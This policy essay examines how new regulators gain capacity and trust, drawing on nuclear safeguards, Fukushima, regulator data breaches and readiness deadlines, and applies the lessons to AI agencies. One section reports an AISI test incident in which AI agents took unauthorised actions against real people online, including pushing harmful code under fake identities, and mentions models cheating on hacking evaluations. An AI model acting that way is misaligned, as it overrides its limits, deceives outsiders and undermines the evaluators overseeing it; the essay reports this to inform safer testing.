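Environmental sampling was the main new technique. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and sends it to a laboratory. Work with uranium releases particles that settle on walls and equipment, and cleaning rarely removes all of them. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre wide holds more than ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to measure what share of them is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The share is 0.7% in natural uranium and usually below 5% in reactor fuel. Particles at 60% in a plant that supposedly makes reactor fuel need an explanation, which may be innocent,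 since second-hand equipment can arrive contaminated.

The IAEA tested environmental sampling near nuclear facilities in 11 countries between September 1993 and March 1995. These countries helped it work out how to take and handle surface wipes and samples of water, plants and sediment. Based on the trials, the Board approved sampling as a routine measure from 1996, according to Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue in *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme*. Inspectors began with enrichment plants and hot cells, the shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material, and at first they wiped surfaces only in places they already had a right to enter.

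The measures that needed new authority became the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved as a model agreement in May 1997. A country that accepts it has to declare more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and can also take samples elsewhere. The country can protect commercial secrets during a visit, for example by covering equipment unrelated to the inspectors' question. Each country has to agree to a protocol separately. More than 140 now have one in force, but North Korea does not.

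### Proven technique or political shock

*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of discussions from the American national laboratory PNNL, traces the Additional Protocol to the IAEA's experiences in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. South Africa had built a small arsenal and dismantled it before opening its records to inspectors, so the agency could try its methods on a country that wanted them to succeed. Iraq and North Korea came as shocks. Laboratories could already measure tiny particles before 1991, but it took Iraq's deception to make governments want inspectors to use the method.

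The shock explains why reform happened when it did, but not which reforms took hold. The four main measures had quite different histories.

| Measure | Had trials shown that it worked? | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special inspections | No | Existing agreements, reaffirmed in 1992 | North Korea refused one in 1993 |
| Wiping surfaces where inspectors already go | Yes, by 1995 | Existing agreements | Routine from 1996 |
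| Short-notice visits and samples elsewhere | Partly | Additional Protocol, 1997 | In use where countries accept it |
| Sampling across wide areas | No | Additional Protocol, once the Board approves the technique | The Board does not appear to have approved it |

Four cases can't settle the matter, particularly since states might have accepted wall wiping without any trials. It requires very little of a country when inspectors are already visiting. The wider visits needed two more years of negotiation, and no field trial could show a government that inspectors would keep its companies' secrets. Political shock seems to have made new access possible, and successful trials seem to have determined how soon inspectors could use the part that needed no new law.

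The last row of the table is itself a capacity condition. Countries that accept the protocol agree in principle to sampling over wide areas, but the IAEA may not ask for it until its Board has approved the technique and the procedures. Almost thirty years later, the Board still does not seem to have given that approval. That may be the right outcome if the method costs too much for what it finds. It is also the outcome to expect when a power depends on a readiness finding with no default date and nobody is in a hurry.

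The trials depended on countries that volunteered, just as Britain's AI Security Institute depends on willing developers. Trials with volunteers help show whether a method works, but they are a poor guide to how a country or company with something to hide will behave.

### Japan's regulator before and after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency had ample legal powers over the country's reactors. But it was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its officials moved between posts in that ministry every few years, so few became experts. In 2007 a team of foreign regulators organised by the IAEA judged the agency effectively independent of the ministry's promotional side and suggested only that the law could make this clearer.

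In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was "profoundly manmade". It found that regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The safety agency knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but gave it no specific instructions to take any.

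The commission also described how regulators had decided years earlier that operators need not prepare for a long loss of power, and had then asked the operators to write the justification. American regulators had ordered precautions against such losses after the attacks of September 2001. Japan's agency learned of these precautions but did not pass them on to the operators.

Expertise and independence are hard to separate in this record. An official who can't calculate the height of a tsunami has to accept the operator's figure, and one who expects to be promoting reactors in two years has little reason to learn how. Hiring seismologists would have helped less than one would expect from the number hired, as long as their superiors answered to the same ministry. The 2007 review is a reason for caution about relying on expert visitors to certify an AI agency. The visitors could see the organisation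 chart, but it would not have shown them that officials habitually asked companies what rules they would like.

In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five commissioners the prime minister appoints with the Diet's consent. The authority is attached to the environment ministry, and the law restricts its staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2014 it absorbed a separate body of several hundred technical specialists, which gave its decision-makers reactor experts on their own staff.

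Japan put the burden on the industry while it rebuilt its regulator, rather than suspending the regulator's powers. Reactors had to pass new standards that took effect in July 2013, and none was running from that September until August 2015. The new authority could take its time over each application because a reactor stayed off while its application was pending. This was safe but expensive, because the country had to import more fuel. In November 2024 the authority refused a restart for the first time, at a reactor in Tsuruga that may stand above an active fault. One refusal in twelve years is weak evidence that the authority is strict, though operators can also withdraw their weakest applications or never submit them.

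An AI law could use the same default while an agency is learning and keep a new model off the market until the agency has cleared it. The AI company would then want the agency to become competent quickly. Japan could use this default because it had other sources of electricity and its reactors would still be useful two years later, but few frontier models would still be useful after that long.

### Inspectors and spies

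After the 1991 war the UN set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had few experts of its own. Governments lent it inspectors and paid them, and the United States flew spy planes for it. From the mid-1990s its teams also carried equipment to listen in on Iraqi communications and learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. They relied on American help to interpret the recordings.

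In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the operation to gather intelligence for its own purposes, and officials confirmed part of the story. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British planes bombed Iraq, and UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors from the beginning, so the spying alone does not explain the breakdown, but it made Iraq's complaint partly true and weakened other governments' support for the commission.

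UNSCOM's successor hired its inspectors as UN employees and paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue, which removed one source of divided loyalty. The change was also an admission that UNSCOM had been open to misuse because it lacked its own capacity and borrowed it from governments that wanted something in return.

The American order on frontier AI raises a similar suspicion because it gives the National Security Agency a central role in testing models. The agency breaks into foreign computers, so it has an obvious use for a model that is good at hacking and for any weakness it finds in a developer's systems. A law could forbid the agency to use what it learns in testing for anything else, and could require the testers to work apart from its intelligence staff. Companies and foreign governments would still have to trust the agency to follow many of these rules.

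### The dispute with Iran

The IAEA now faces the same accusation, though so far no evidence like that about Iraq has emerged. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. Naharnet reported that Iran's foreign minister accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of helping to bring about the bombing through a critical report on Iran's cooperation, and that Iran's parliament approved a bill to suspend that cooperation. There were also Iranian accusations that the agency had given Israel information to help it attack. Grossi called these "lies", according to The Jerusalem Post.

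The charge resurfaced in November 2026, when Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Grossi was relaying information to Iran's enemies. The agency did not immediately respond, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). A week later the agency sent its members a confidential report, which said that Iran had written to it about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme and had stressed that the agency's activities had to stay confidential. The Associated Press saw the report the day it went out and published these details in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026).

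Iran's complaint about leaks is therefore sound, but its complaint that the agency handed targets to an air force is unproven. The agency's confidential reports do reach journalists, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* describes an Iranian ambassador's protest about this years earlier. A report sent to so many governments is unlikely to stay secret. But leaking a summary is very different from handing over targets, and Eslami's reported remarks offer no evidence that the agency did the latter. Iran has also been accused of obtaining the agency's secrets. Days before the 2025 war, Grossi said the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and studied the agency's confidential documents, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025).

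Iran has other reasons to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites. Its enemies attacked again in February 2026, and it told the agency in November that monitoring talks could not go ahead under threat of further attacks. Uncertainty about what survived may also be useful to Iran. It is therefore impossible to say how much access the agency lost over confidentiality. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but the agency has not been able to verify Iran's stock since June 2025 and does not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant is.

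An AI agency that holds developers' secrets should expect such accusations whenever a competitor seems to know too much, and it will rarely be able to prove that it leaked nothing. Keeping records of who opened which file, and letting an outsider inspect them, would at least leave less to dispute.

### Counting uranium and counting models

Even after seventeen months without access, the IAEA can say what it is looking for. Iran's stock was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. The stock contains 10.6 times that amount, in line with Grossi's warning that Iran could build as many as ten bombs. Removing enough for one bomb would make the stock about 42 kilograms lighter, which inspectors could detect by weighing it.

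Inspectors cannot detect the theft of a model by weighing what remains, as they can with nuclear material. The developer's files would still match their fingerprints after a theft, so monthly checks would not reveal that anyone else had a copy. A training run also leaves no dust for inspectors to sample. Once an operator has deleted the logs, a data centre that trained an undeclared model last year looks much like one that spent the year answering customers.

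AI chips are the nearest thing to uranium because they are physical, scarce and numbered, so the IAEA's methods carry over better to compute monitoring than to weight access or model testing. But the amount of compute that matters keeps changing, whereas nuclear inspectors have used twenty-five kilograms of uranium as a working figure for decades. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in a year, as Ball expected, an AI inspectorate would face the same problem as a nuclear one if a bomb needed a tenth as much uranium each year as the year before.

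Nuclear technology changes slowly, which also gave the IAEA time to be careful. It spent about eighteen months on field trials and two more years on the protocol, and wiping surfaces still works because uranium's behaviour hasn't changed since 1995. Mississippi could take more than three years to rebuild its programme because hospitals' radiation sources changed little between 2022 and 2025. AI models change too quickly for such timetables. If a law approved particular tests one by one, as the protocol does for sampling over wide areas, the models each test was designed for would probably be out of use by the time it was approved.

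## Security failures at regulators

Iran could not prove that the IAEA had given its secrets to an enemy, but the evidence of failures at some other public bodies is much firmer because they reported the failures themselves. In 2024 and 2025, two American agencies told companies that hackers had broken into systems used for confidential files. In 2026, Britain's AISI reported that AI agents it was testing had tried to deceive people who were not involved in the test. None of these failures came from poor inspection, so testing the agencies' inspection skills would not have predicted them.

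### One target for many secrets

Storing several developers' weights in one building makes it far likelier that thieves get them all. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance a year of losing their weights. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five lose them in the same year is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. If an agency with equally good defences keeps copies of all five models, the chance jumps to about 2%, because one break-in is enough. (The real risks are not independent, since developers use some of the same software and cloud providers, but the jump would still be large.)

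An agency can be a valuable target for theft even if it holds no model weights. Its test records describe ways to bypass each model's safeguards, including some that the developer has not yet blocked, and its compute register lists where the chips are.

### The bank regulator's emails

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises more than 1,000 American banks with over $16 trillion in assets. On 11 February 2025 it learned of unusual activity between an administrator's account and staff mailboxes, and the next day it confirmed that the activity was unauthorised, as the OCC (2025) announced that April. Microsoft had warned the agency, according to Sagalow (2025), a reporter at S&P Global.

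Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reports that the intruders at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) spied on more than 100 accounts. They read more than 150,000 emails from mailboxes that included those of senior deputy comptrollers and supervisors of international banks, according to Tech Monitor.

Sagalow says the spying began in May 2023, while Tech Monitor, citing Bloomberg, says June. It therefore lasted 20 or 21 months, longer than the "year and a half" Sagalow also mentions. The intruders got 150,000 emails, or about 250 a day over 20 months.

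The OCC was slow to grasp how serious the breach was. In February it referred to a "limited number" of affected accounts, according to TechRadar's *US regulator OCC notifies Congress of major security breach*. On 8 April it told Congress that the breach was a major incident. The emails had contained "highly sensitive information" about banks' finances that the OCC used in its examinations, according to RegReport's *OCC now describes February security breach as 'major incident'* (2025). When the agency wrote to the banks on 14 April, 62 days after the first warning, it was still working out what data the intruders had compromised, according to Orrick's *OCC provides an update on its security breach given institutional risk* (2025).

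Many banks had already learned of the breach from the news. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending information to the OCC electronically, and Sagalow says Bank of America did too. They could still use paper or flash drives, which are slower. A former OCC lawyer told Sagalow that the caution was reasonable because banks also owe confidentiality to other parties.

After the breach, the OCC received information more slowly from some of the largest banks it supervises, even though it kept all its legal powers and the breach had nothing to do with how well its examiners could judge a loan. An AI agency that relies on voluntary access would be in a worse position, because a developer that no longer trusted it could stop sharing information altogether.

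Moving some of this information from email to a more secure archive would have limited the damage, and a cybersecurity lawyer told Sagalow that she would have expected the OCC to do so. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Notifies Congress of "Major Cybersecurity Event"*, the OCC's acting head, Rodney Hood, promised accountability for "any missed internal findings", so there may have been earlier warnings that nobody acted on. Someone assessing an AI agency should search its mailboxes for developers' secrets, because staff may email them even if the agency has a written policy on secure storage.

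### The files on chemical plants

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend the American government's networks. It also used to regulate security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack. High-risk plants had to send it an assessment of their weaknesses and a plan describing their fences, alarms and computer defences.

Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder got into a device that controlled remote access to the system holding these files. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports that the intruder installed a hidden program for running commands and used it several times over two days. The breach happened even though CISA knew this weakness well and had ordered other federal agencies days earlier to protect devices of the same make.

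CISA found no evidence that the intruder took any data or got beyond the device. This finding is fairly reassuring because CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. CISA still classed the intrusion as a major incident because of the number of people and organisations whose data had been at risk.

An AI agency could not rely on encryption to the same extent. It can encrypt a model's stored weights, but it has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine at that moment may be able to copy them.

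CISA wrote to the plants on 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion (CISA, 2024). It had also held the names and birth dates of people the plants wanted checked for terrorist links, but had never collected their addresses. It therefore had to ask the plants to warn these people, and the plants were free to refuse.

The files went back to June 2007. Congress had let the law behind the programme expire in July 2023, so by the time of the intrusion CISA had held confidential files for six months without the authority to use them for regulation. A staged system can likewise leave an agency holding data it collected under a power it lost by failing a retest. The law should state in advance what the agency must delete or return, and by when.

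### The incident at Britain's institute

AISI's failure is the most instructive for AI regulators because it had so much relevant expertise. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute "highly effective" and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. AISI was also an authority on containing AI agents. In August 2025 it had published a toolkit for testing them safely, and in March 2026 a test of whether they could escape their sandboxes. On 7 July 2026 it described using frontier models to look for faults in its own research platform. Two weeks later it reported finding models that cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

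AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident that began on 25 July, during an experiment in which agents built on seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

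| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, as it normally did in hacking tests, so they did not have to break out of their test environment to get online. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible by legitimate means.

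AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A small trial might have revealed the problem. If 21% of Mythos 5's runs go wrong, the chance that at least one of ten runs will go wrong is about 90% (1 − 0.79¹⁰). That estimate is rough because the runs were not fully independent, as some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The trial would also have needed a convincing imitation of the internet, since a model that recognised it as fake might have behaved differently.

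AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, up to three days after the first unauthorised action. Staff stopped the runs within an hour and cut off internal access to the most capable models. AISI published its report a week later and arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incident. It also paused its highest-risk hacking tests.

With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI then tightened controls on internet access, added monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test, and revised how it designs tests. It resumed most testing about nine weeks after discovering the incident, as it announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI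 cybertesting incident* (2026). A later post (AISI, 2026) sets out a stricter principle, that test environments must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves.

### What the institute's restraint cost

The pause had a drawback, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6 on 22 September, while it was still in force. AISI did keep studying the danger it had discovered. On 28 September it reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Using simulations gave AISI evidence about the behaviour without putting outsiders at risk.

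The institute also temporarily lost access to new models, though apparently for a different reason. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. An official said this was because the companies were American, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The government dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Kelly also reports that Anthropic had not submitted an earlier model that month, so the incident may have lost AISI some goodwill, but nothing in these accounts connects the two.

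AISI's openness probably helped, and so did the timing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the break-in at Hugging Face that July happened during OpenAI's own safety testing. Developers were therefore in a poor position to criticize anyone else's security.

AISI was much quicker than the two American agencies to tell outsiders what had gone wrong.

| Agency | Time before discovery | From discovery to notice |
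|---|---|---|
| OCC | 20 to 21 months | 15 days to a public notice, 62 to a letter to banks |
| CISA | Up to 3 days | 146 days to a letter to plants |
| AISI | Up to 3 days | 7 days to a public report |

A law could easily discourage this kind of disclosure. AISI had no statutory powers to lose when it published its report, but if an agency automatically lost its right to test models after any reported incident, its staff would have a strong reason to call the next one minor. A better rule would suspend only the activity that went wrong, as AISI did voluntarily, and remove a whole power only if the agency hid a failure or left it unrepaired. The exception is copies of model weights, which an agency should still lose at once if its defences fail.

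These cases can't show how often regulators suffer such failures, because they include only those that the agencies discovered and disclosed. The OCC's failure might have lasted even longer if Microsoft had not noticed it.

### Five levels of protection for model weights

Assessors need a scale to rate security. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published one for protecting model weights. Its five levels are based on how strong an attacker a developer can probably stop.

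| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
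| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each score on this scale describes security against a particular kind of attacker. An office with excellent locks and trained guards might still only be at level 2, because a criminal gang could bribe one of its engineers. RAND expected reaching level 5 to take years of work and help from governments.

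Developers have published more about the security level they aim for than about the level they reach. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard meant to stop most attackers who do not work for a state. It excluded state hackers who specifically target the company and the company's most sophisticated insiders, so it came close to level 3 but did not fully meet it. Google DeepMind's safety framework that year recommended between level 2 and level 4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities were. Both documents are the companies' own statements of their plans, and an outsider would have to attack the defences to find out whether they work.

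The incidents of 2026 are indirect evidence that developers' security has been uneven. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests, all in test environments built by the same outside partner. One happened in January and the company did not find it until August, whereas AISI found its own incident within days. Reuters reported that Anthropic responded by pausing outside hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes new security measures for its research environments. These failures concern what models did during tests and do not show that anyone could have stolen the weights, but a company that did not know for seven months that its test machines were online may have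 other gaps in its knowledge of its own network.

An agency's level can also fall while its defences stay the same, because AI is making skilled attacks cheaper. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two of OpenAI's models have beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built. AISI put the newer model's median cost at $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra initial access, so a well-guarded cluster would be harder to break into. Still, if a criminal with $10,000 can buy the work of ten professionals, a level 2 attacker can afford an attack that used to belong at level 3. An agency's security certificate should therefore expire as quickly as its certificate of testing skill.

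### Whether matching the company is enough

Some would say that an agency need only be as secure as the company it inspects. If the developer protects its model weights at security level 3, spies will attack the developer, so protecting the government's copy at level 5 would waste money. This argument has some force when the developer is careless, because a well-secured agency then adds little to a risk that is already high.

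Every extra copy adds risk. If a developer has a 2% yearly risk of theft, an agency that is only as secure as the developer nearly doubles the total risk. To raise it by only a tenth, the agency would have to keep its own risk at about 0.2%, a tenth of the developer's. An agency that holds copies from several developers is also a more valuable target, so the same defences will face stronger attackers.

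A more careful version of the objection is that a government copy of a model adds little to the risk of theft from the copies that already exist. A developer with many customers may run its model in twenty data centres. If each has a 0.1% chance of a theft, the total chance is 1.98%, and a government copy guarded equally well raises it only to 2.08%. That would be a small increase in risk for a much better inspection, but only if a new agency can run its first secure cluster as well as an experienced company runs its twentieth.

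The agency could also keep each copy for less time. A 5% yearly risk of theft becomes about 0.4% if the agency deletes the copy after 30 days. This works against a thief who breaks in once and leaves. But an intruder who stayed for 20 months, as at the OCC, could copy every model the agency held during that time, so deleting copies quickly helps only if the agency is also good at detecting intruders.

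Regulators could keep inspectors away from the weights, but Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks. Inspectors can do much of this work at the developer's office, but an intruder could still get in through their accounts.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to identify seven kinds of risk from outside access, including stolen passwords, accidental exposure and access that continues after the work is over. Google supported the project. The study covers private evaluators, not government regulators, but an agency's inspectors would use similar accounts. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*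 highlights the study's warning about permission to change a model's internals, which an intruder could use to corrupt the model undetected. Inspectors who need to retrain a model should therefore work on a separate copy that the developer never deploys.

According to the same article, evaluators may keep their access indefinitely if there are no standard procedures for ending it. An assessor could check an agency for this fault in an afternoon by listing everyone who left in the past year and testing which of their accounts still work.

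## Who declares an agency ready

An assessor can count how many planted faults an agency found and how many old accounts still work, but somebody must decide whether the results are good enough for the power to take effect. Whoever decides can withhold the power from a capable agency, grant it to a weak one, or demand something unrelated in return for a decision.

### The audit board's 270 days

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit public companies. Section 101(d) gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, 270 days to determine that the board was properly organised and had the capacity to do its work. Until the SEC made this determination, the board could not register,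 inspect or discipline audit firms. Starting 180 days after the determination, a firm could not legally audit a public company unless it was registered with the board.

The SEC (2003) announced its finding on 25 April 2003, one day before the deadline. The SEC's 180-day period ran from that date, so registration became compulsory for American firms on 22 October.

The board's first chairman, William Webster, resigned in November 2002, within weeks of his appointment, after it emerged that he had headed the audit committee of a company accused of fraud. Five months later the board still had only an acting chairman. In its announcement, the SEC praised the members for four months of work and cited the statute, but described no test that the board had passed.

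The board qualified partly by adopting the rules of the profession it was about to regulate. On the day the SEC (2003) found the board ready, it also approved the board's interim standards, which were the accounting profession's own rules as they stood on 16 April. Congress had allowed this shortcut, and it was probably sensible. According to the PCAOB, the SEC approved the board's budget and its rules for collecting fees only on 1 August, more than three months after finding it ready.

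The SEC knew the subject well but was not a neutral judge. It had appointed the board's members, could remove them for good cause, and had to approve the board's rules and budget. Declaring the board unready would have meant admitting its own failure. This gave the SEC a reason to find the board ready, which protected the board from obstruction but made the finding weaker evidence of capacity.

Section 101 has no fallback for a missed deadline. Without a finding, the board's duties would not have begun, and each day the SEC delayed would have given audit firms another day without compulsory registration. Nobody exploited this gap, perhaps because the Senate had passed the law by 99 votes to 0 and few politicians wanted to be seen helping auditors. An AI law may not have as much support when its readiness finding is due.

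### The European Central Bank's start date

Article 33 of the European Union's 2013 regulation on bank supervision set 4 November 2014 as the date for the European Central Bank (ECB) to take over its new supervisory tasks. From November 2013, the ECB had to report its progress every quarter to the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. If the reports and the discussions that followed showed that it would not be ready, the ECB could set a later date, taking into account its staff, its reporting procedures and its arrangements with national supervisors.

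Only the ECB could postpone the start under this clause. A bank that disliked the change could argue that the ECB was unready, but it could not delay the start, and neither could the Parliament or the Council without changing the law. The drawback is that nobody could make an overconfident ECB wait. That was tolerable for a central bank taking over from experienced supervisors, many of whose staff it could hire or work with. It would be much riskier for a new AI agency that wanted to hold copies of model weights.

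The regulation also let the ECB practise for a year before the takeover. It could investigate banks, demand information and carry out most of its tasks, but it could not issue supervisory decisions. It used the time to examine the balance sheets of 130 banks, and in October 2014 it reported that 25 of them had been short of capital at the end of 2013. It took over on 4 November, as planned.

The ban on early decisions had one exception. If the euro area's rescue fund unanimously asked the ECB to supervise a bank as a condition of putting money into it, the ECB could start immediately. An AI law could copy both the ban and the exception. During its first year, an agency might examine models and demand documents while another body kept the right to issue orders, with a narrow exception for emergencies.

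### A bureau without a director

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in July 2010, in response to the financial crisis. A single director, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run it. The bureau took over some of its powers from seven existing agencies. It also gained new ones, such as the power to supervise payday lenders and mortgage brokers, which no federal agency had supervised before.

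Until the Senate confirmed a director, the law let the Treasury secretary run the bureau, but apparently only with the powers the bureau had taken over from other agencies. Thorson and Coleman (2011), the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Board, concluded that from 21 July 2011 the bureau could write rules under existing consumer laws and examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets. They also concluded that, without a confirmed director, it could not use its new authority to ban abusive practices, require clearer disclosure forms or examine lenders that were not banks. The Congressional Research Service, in *Limitations on the Secretary of the Treasury's Authority to Exercise the Powers*, read the law in much the same way, though it considered the point debatable and warned that companies might sue if the Treasury went further.

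It is reasonable to require a new agency to have a leader in place, but this condition gave the Senate's minority bargaining power. In May 2011, 44 of the 47 Republican senators vowed to block any nominee, according to CNNMoney's *Republicans* (2011). Ending debate on a nomination took 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators would have been enough to block one.

Senate Republicans wanted a five-member commission to run the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead of a director, Congress to control its budget each year, and bank regulators to be able to override it, as American Banker's *Senate GOP Vows Not to Confirm Any CFPB Nominee Without Agency Changes* reported. None of these demands concerned whether the bureau could do its job. They had some merit, because a lone director with a guaranteed budget answers to very few people. But the Republicans had already argued for changes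 to the bureau's structure when Congress debated the law, and lost.

In fact, much of the bureau was ready. American Banker reported in January 2012 that the team responsible for nonbank lenders had been in place for months but could do little. The CFPB had recruited examiners from federal and state regulators and published their examination manual in October. It had also agreed to share information with regulators in 42 states.

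A president can fill posts without a Senate vote during a recess. On 4 January 2012, President Obama appointed Richard Cordray as director during what he considered a recess. The new supervision programme began the next day, five and a half months after the bureau had taken over its other powers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Early Agenda of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* treats the appointment as enough to give the bureau its new powers. But Republican senators argued that the law required a Senate-confirmed director, according to Orrick's *CFPB Launches Nonbank Supervision Program* (2012).

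Their argument became stronger in January 2013, when a federal appeals court ruled that appointments Obama had made to a labour board in the same way were unconstitutional. *McConnell, 42 Senators Demand Accountability and Transparency* (Office of Senator Mitch McConnell, 2013) announced that 43 senators were renewing the three demands and said the ruling applied equally to Cordray. A court might later decide that the bureau had never had the powers it was now using.

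The deadlock ended because Democrats were preparing to change the Senate's rules so that a minority could no longer block nominees, a threat unrelated to consumer finance. In July 2013 the two sides agreed to hold votes on seven stalled appointments. In return, the Democrats dropped the rule change for the time being and Obama replaced two of his nominees to the labour board, according to the Star Tribune's *Senate approves Cordray to head consumer agency after GOP ends blockade* (2013). The Senate voted 71 to 29 to end the blockade, with 17 Republicans in favour, as HuffPost's *Richard Cordray Confirmed As Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Director* reports. It then confirmed Cordray by 66 to 34.

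The senators who blocked Richard Cordray's confirmation won none of the structural changes they demanded. Senator Bob Corker conceded that there had been no way to get the changes before the vote, according to Financial Advisor's *Cordray's Confirmation Unleashes U.S. Consumer Bureau Powers*. But the blockade delayed the bureau's new powers and left them in legal doubt for another eighteen months. Venable's *The Senate's Confirmation of Richard Cordray* (2013) pointed out that without a deal, Cordray's temporary term would have ended in December 2013. The bureau could then have lost its new powers again. The American testing centre now has only an acting director. If Congress tied the centre's powers to a confirmed director, the centre's opponents could hold up those powers by blocking the confirmation.

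### Europe's dropped readiness trigger

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a finding on whether technical standards, rather than an agency, were ready. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the Commission explained that the standards companies needed were late, and that countries were late in naming the national authorities and the bodies that would certify products. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the full standards might not arrive before December 2026.

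Under the proposal, the rules would begin after the Commission decides that adequate support for compliance is available. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, they would apply to stand-alone high-risk systems six months after the decision and to systems built into certain products twelve months after it. If the Commission never made the decision, the rules would still begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

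Companies could not plan around such a decision. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) told clients that nobody knew when it would come and advised them to keep preparing. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* warned that the countdown to compliance could also start sooner than companies expected. The Commission could count its own guidelines as support for compliance, so it would have written some of the evidence for its own finding.

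The European Parliament's legal affairs committee rejected these "floating" dates in a draft opinion, according to VinciWorks' *The Digital Omnibus isn't a way to just buy time*. In March 2026 the two lead committees voted 101 to 9 for fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* reports that the committees believed the trigger left businesses in limbo. At least one trade body, the sporting goods federation FESI, had lobbied for the change, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus*.

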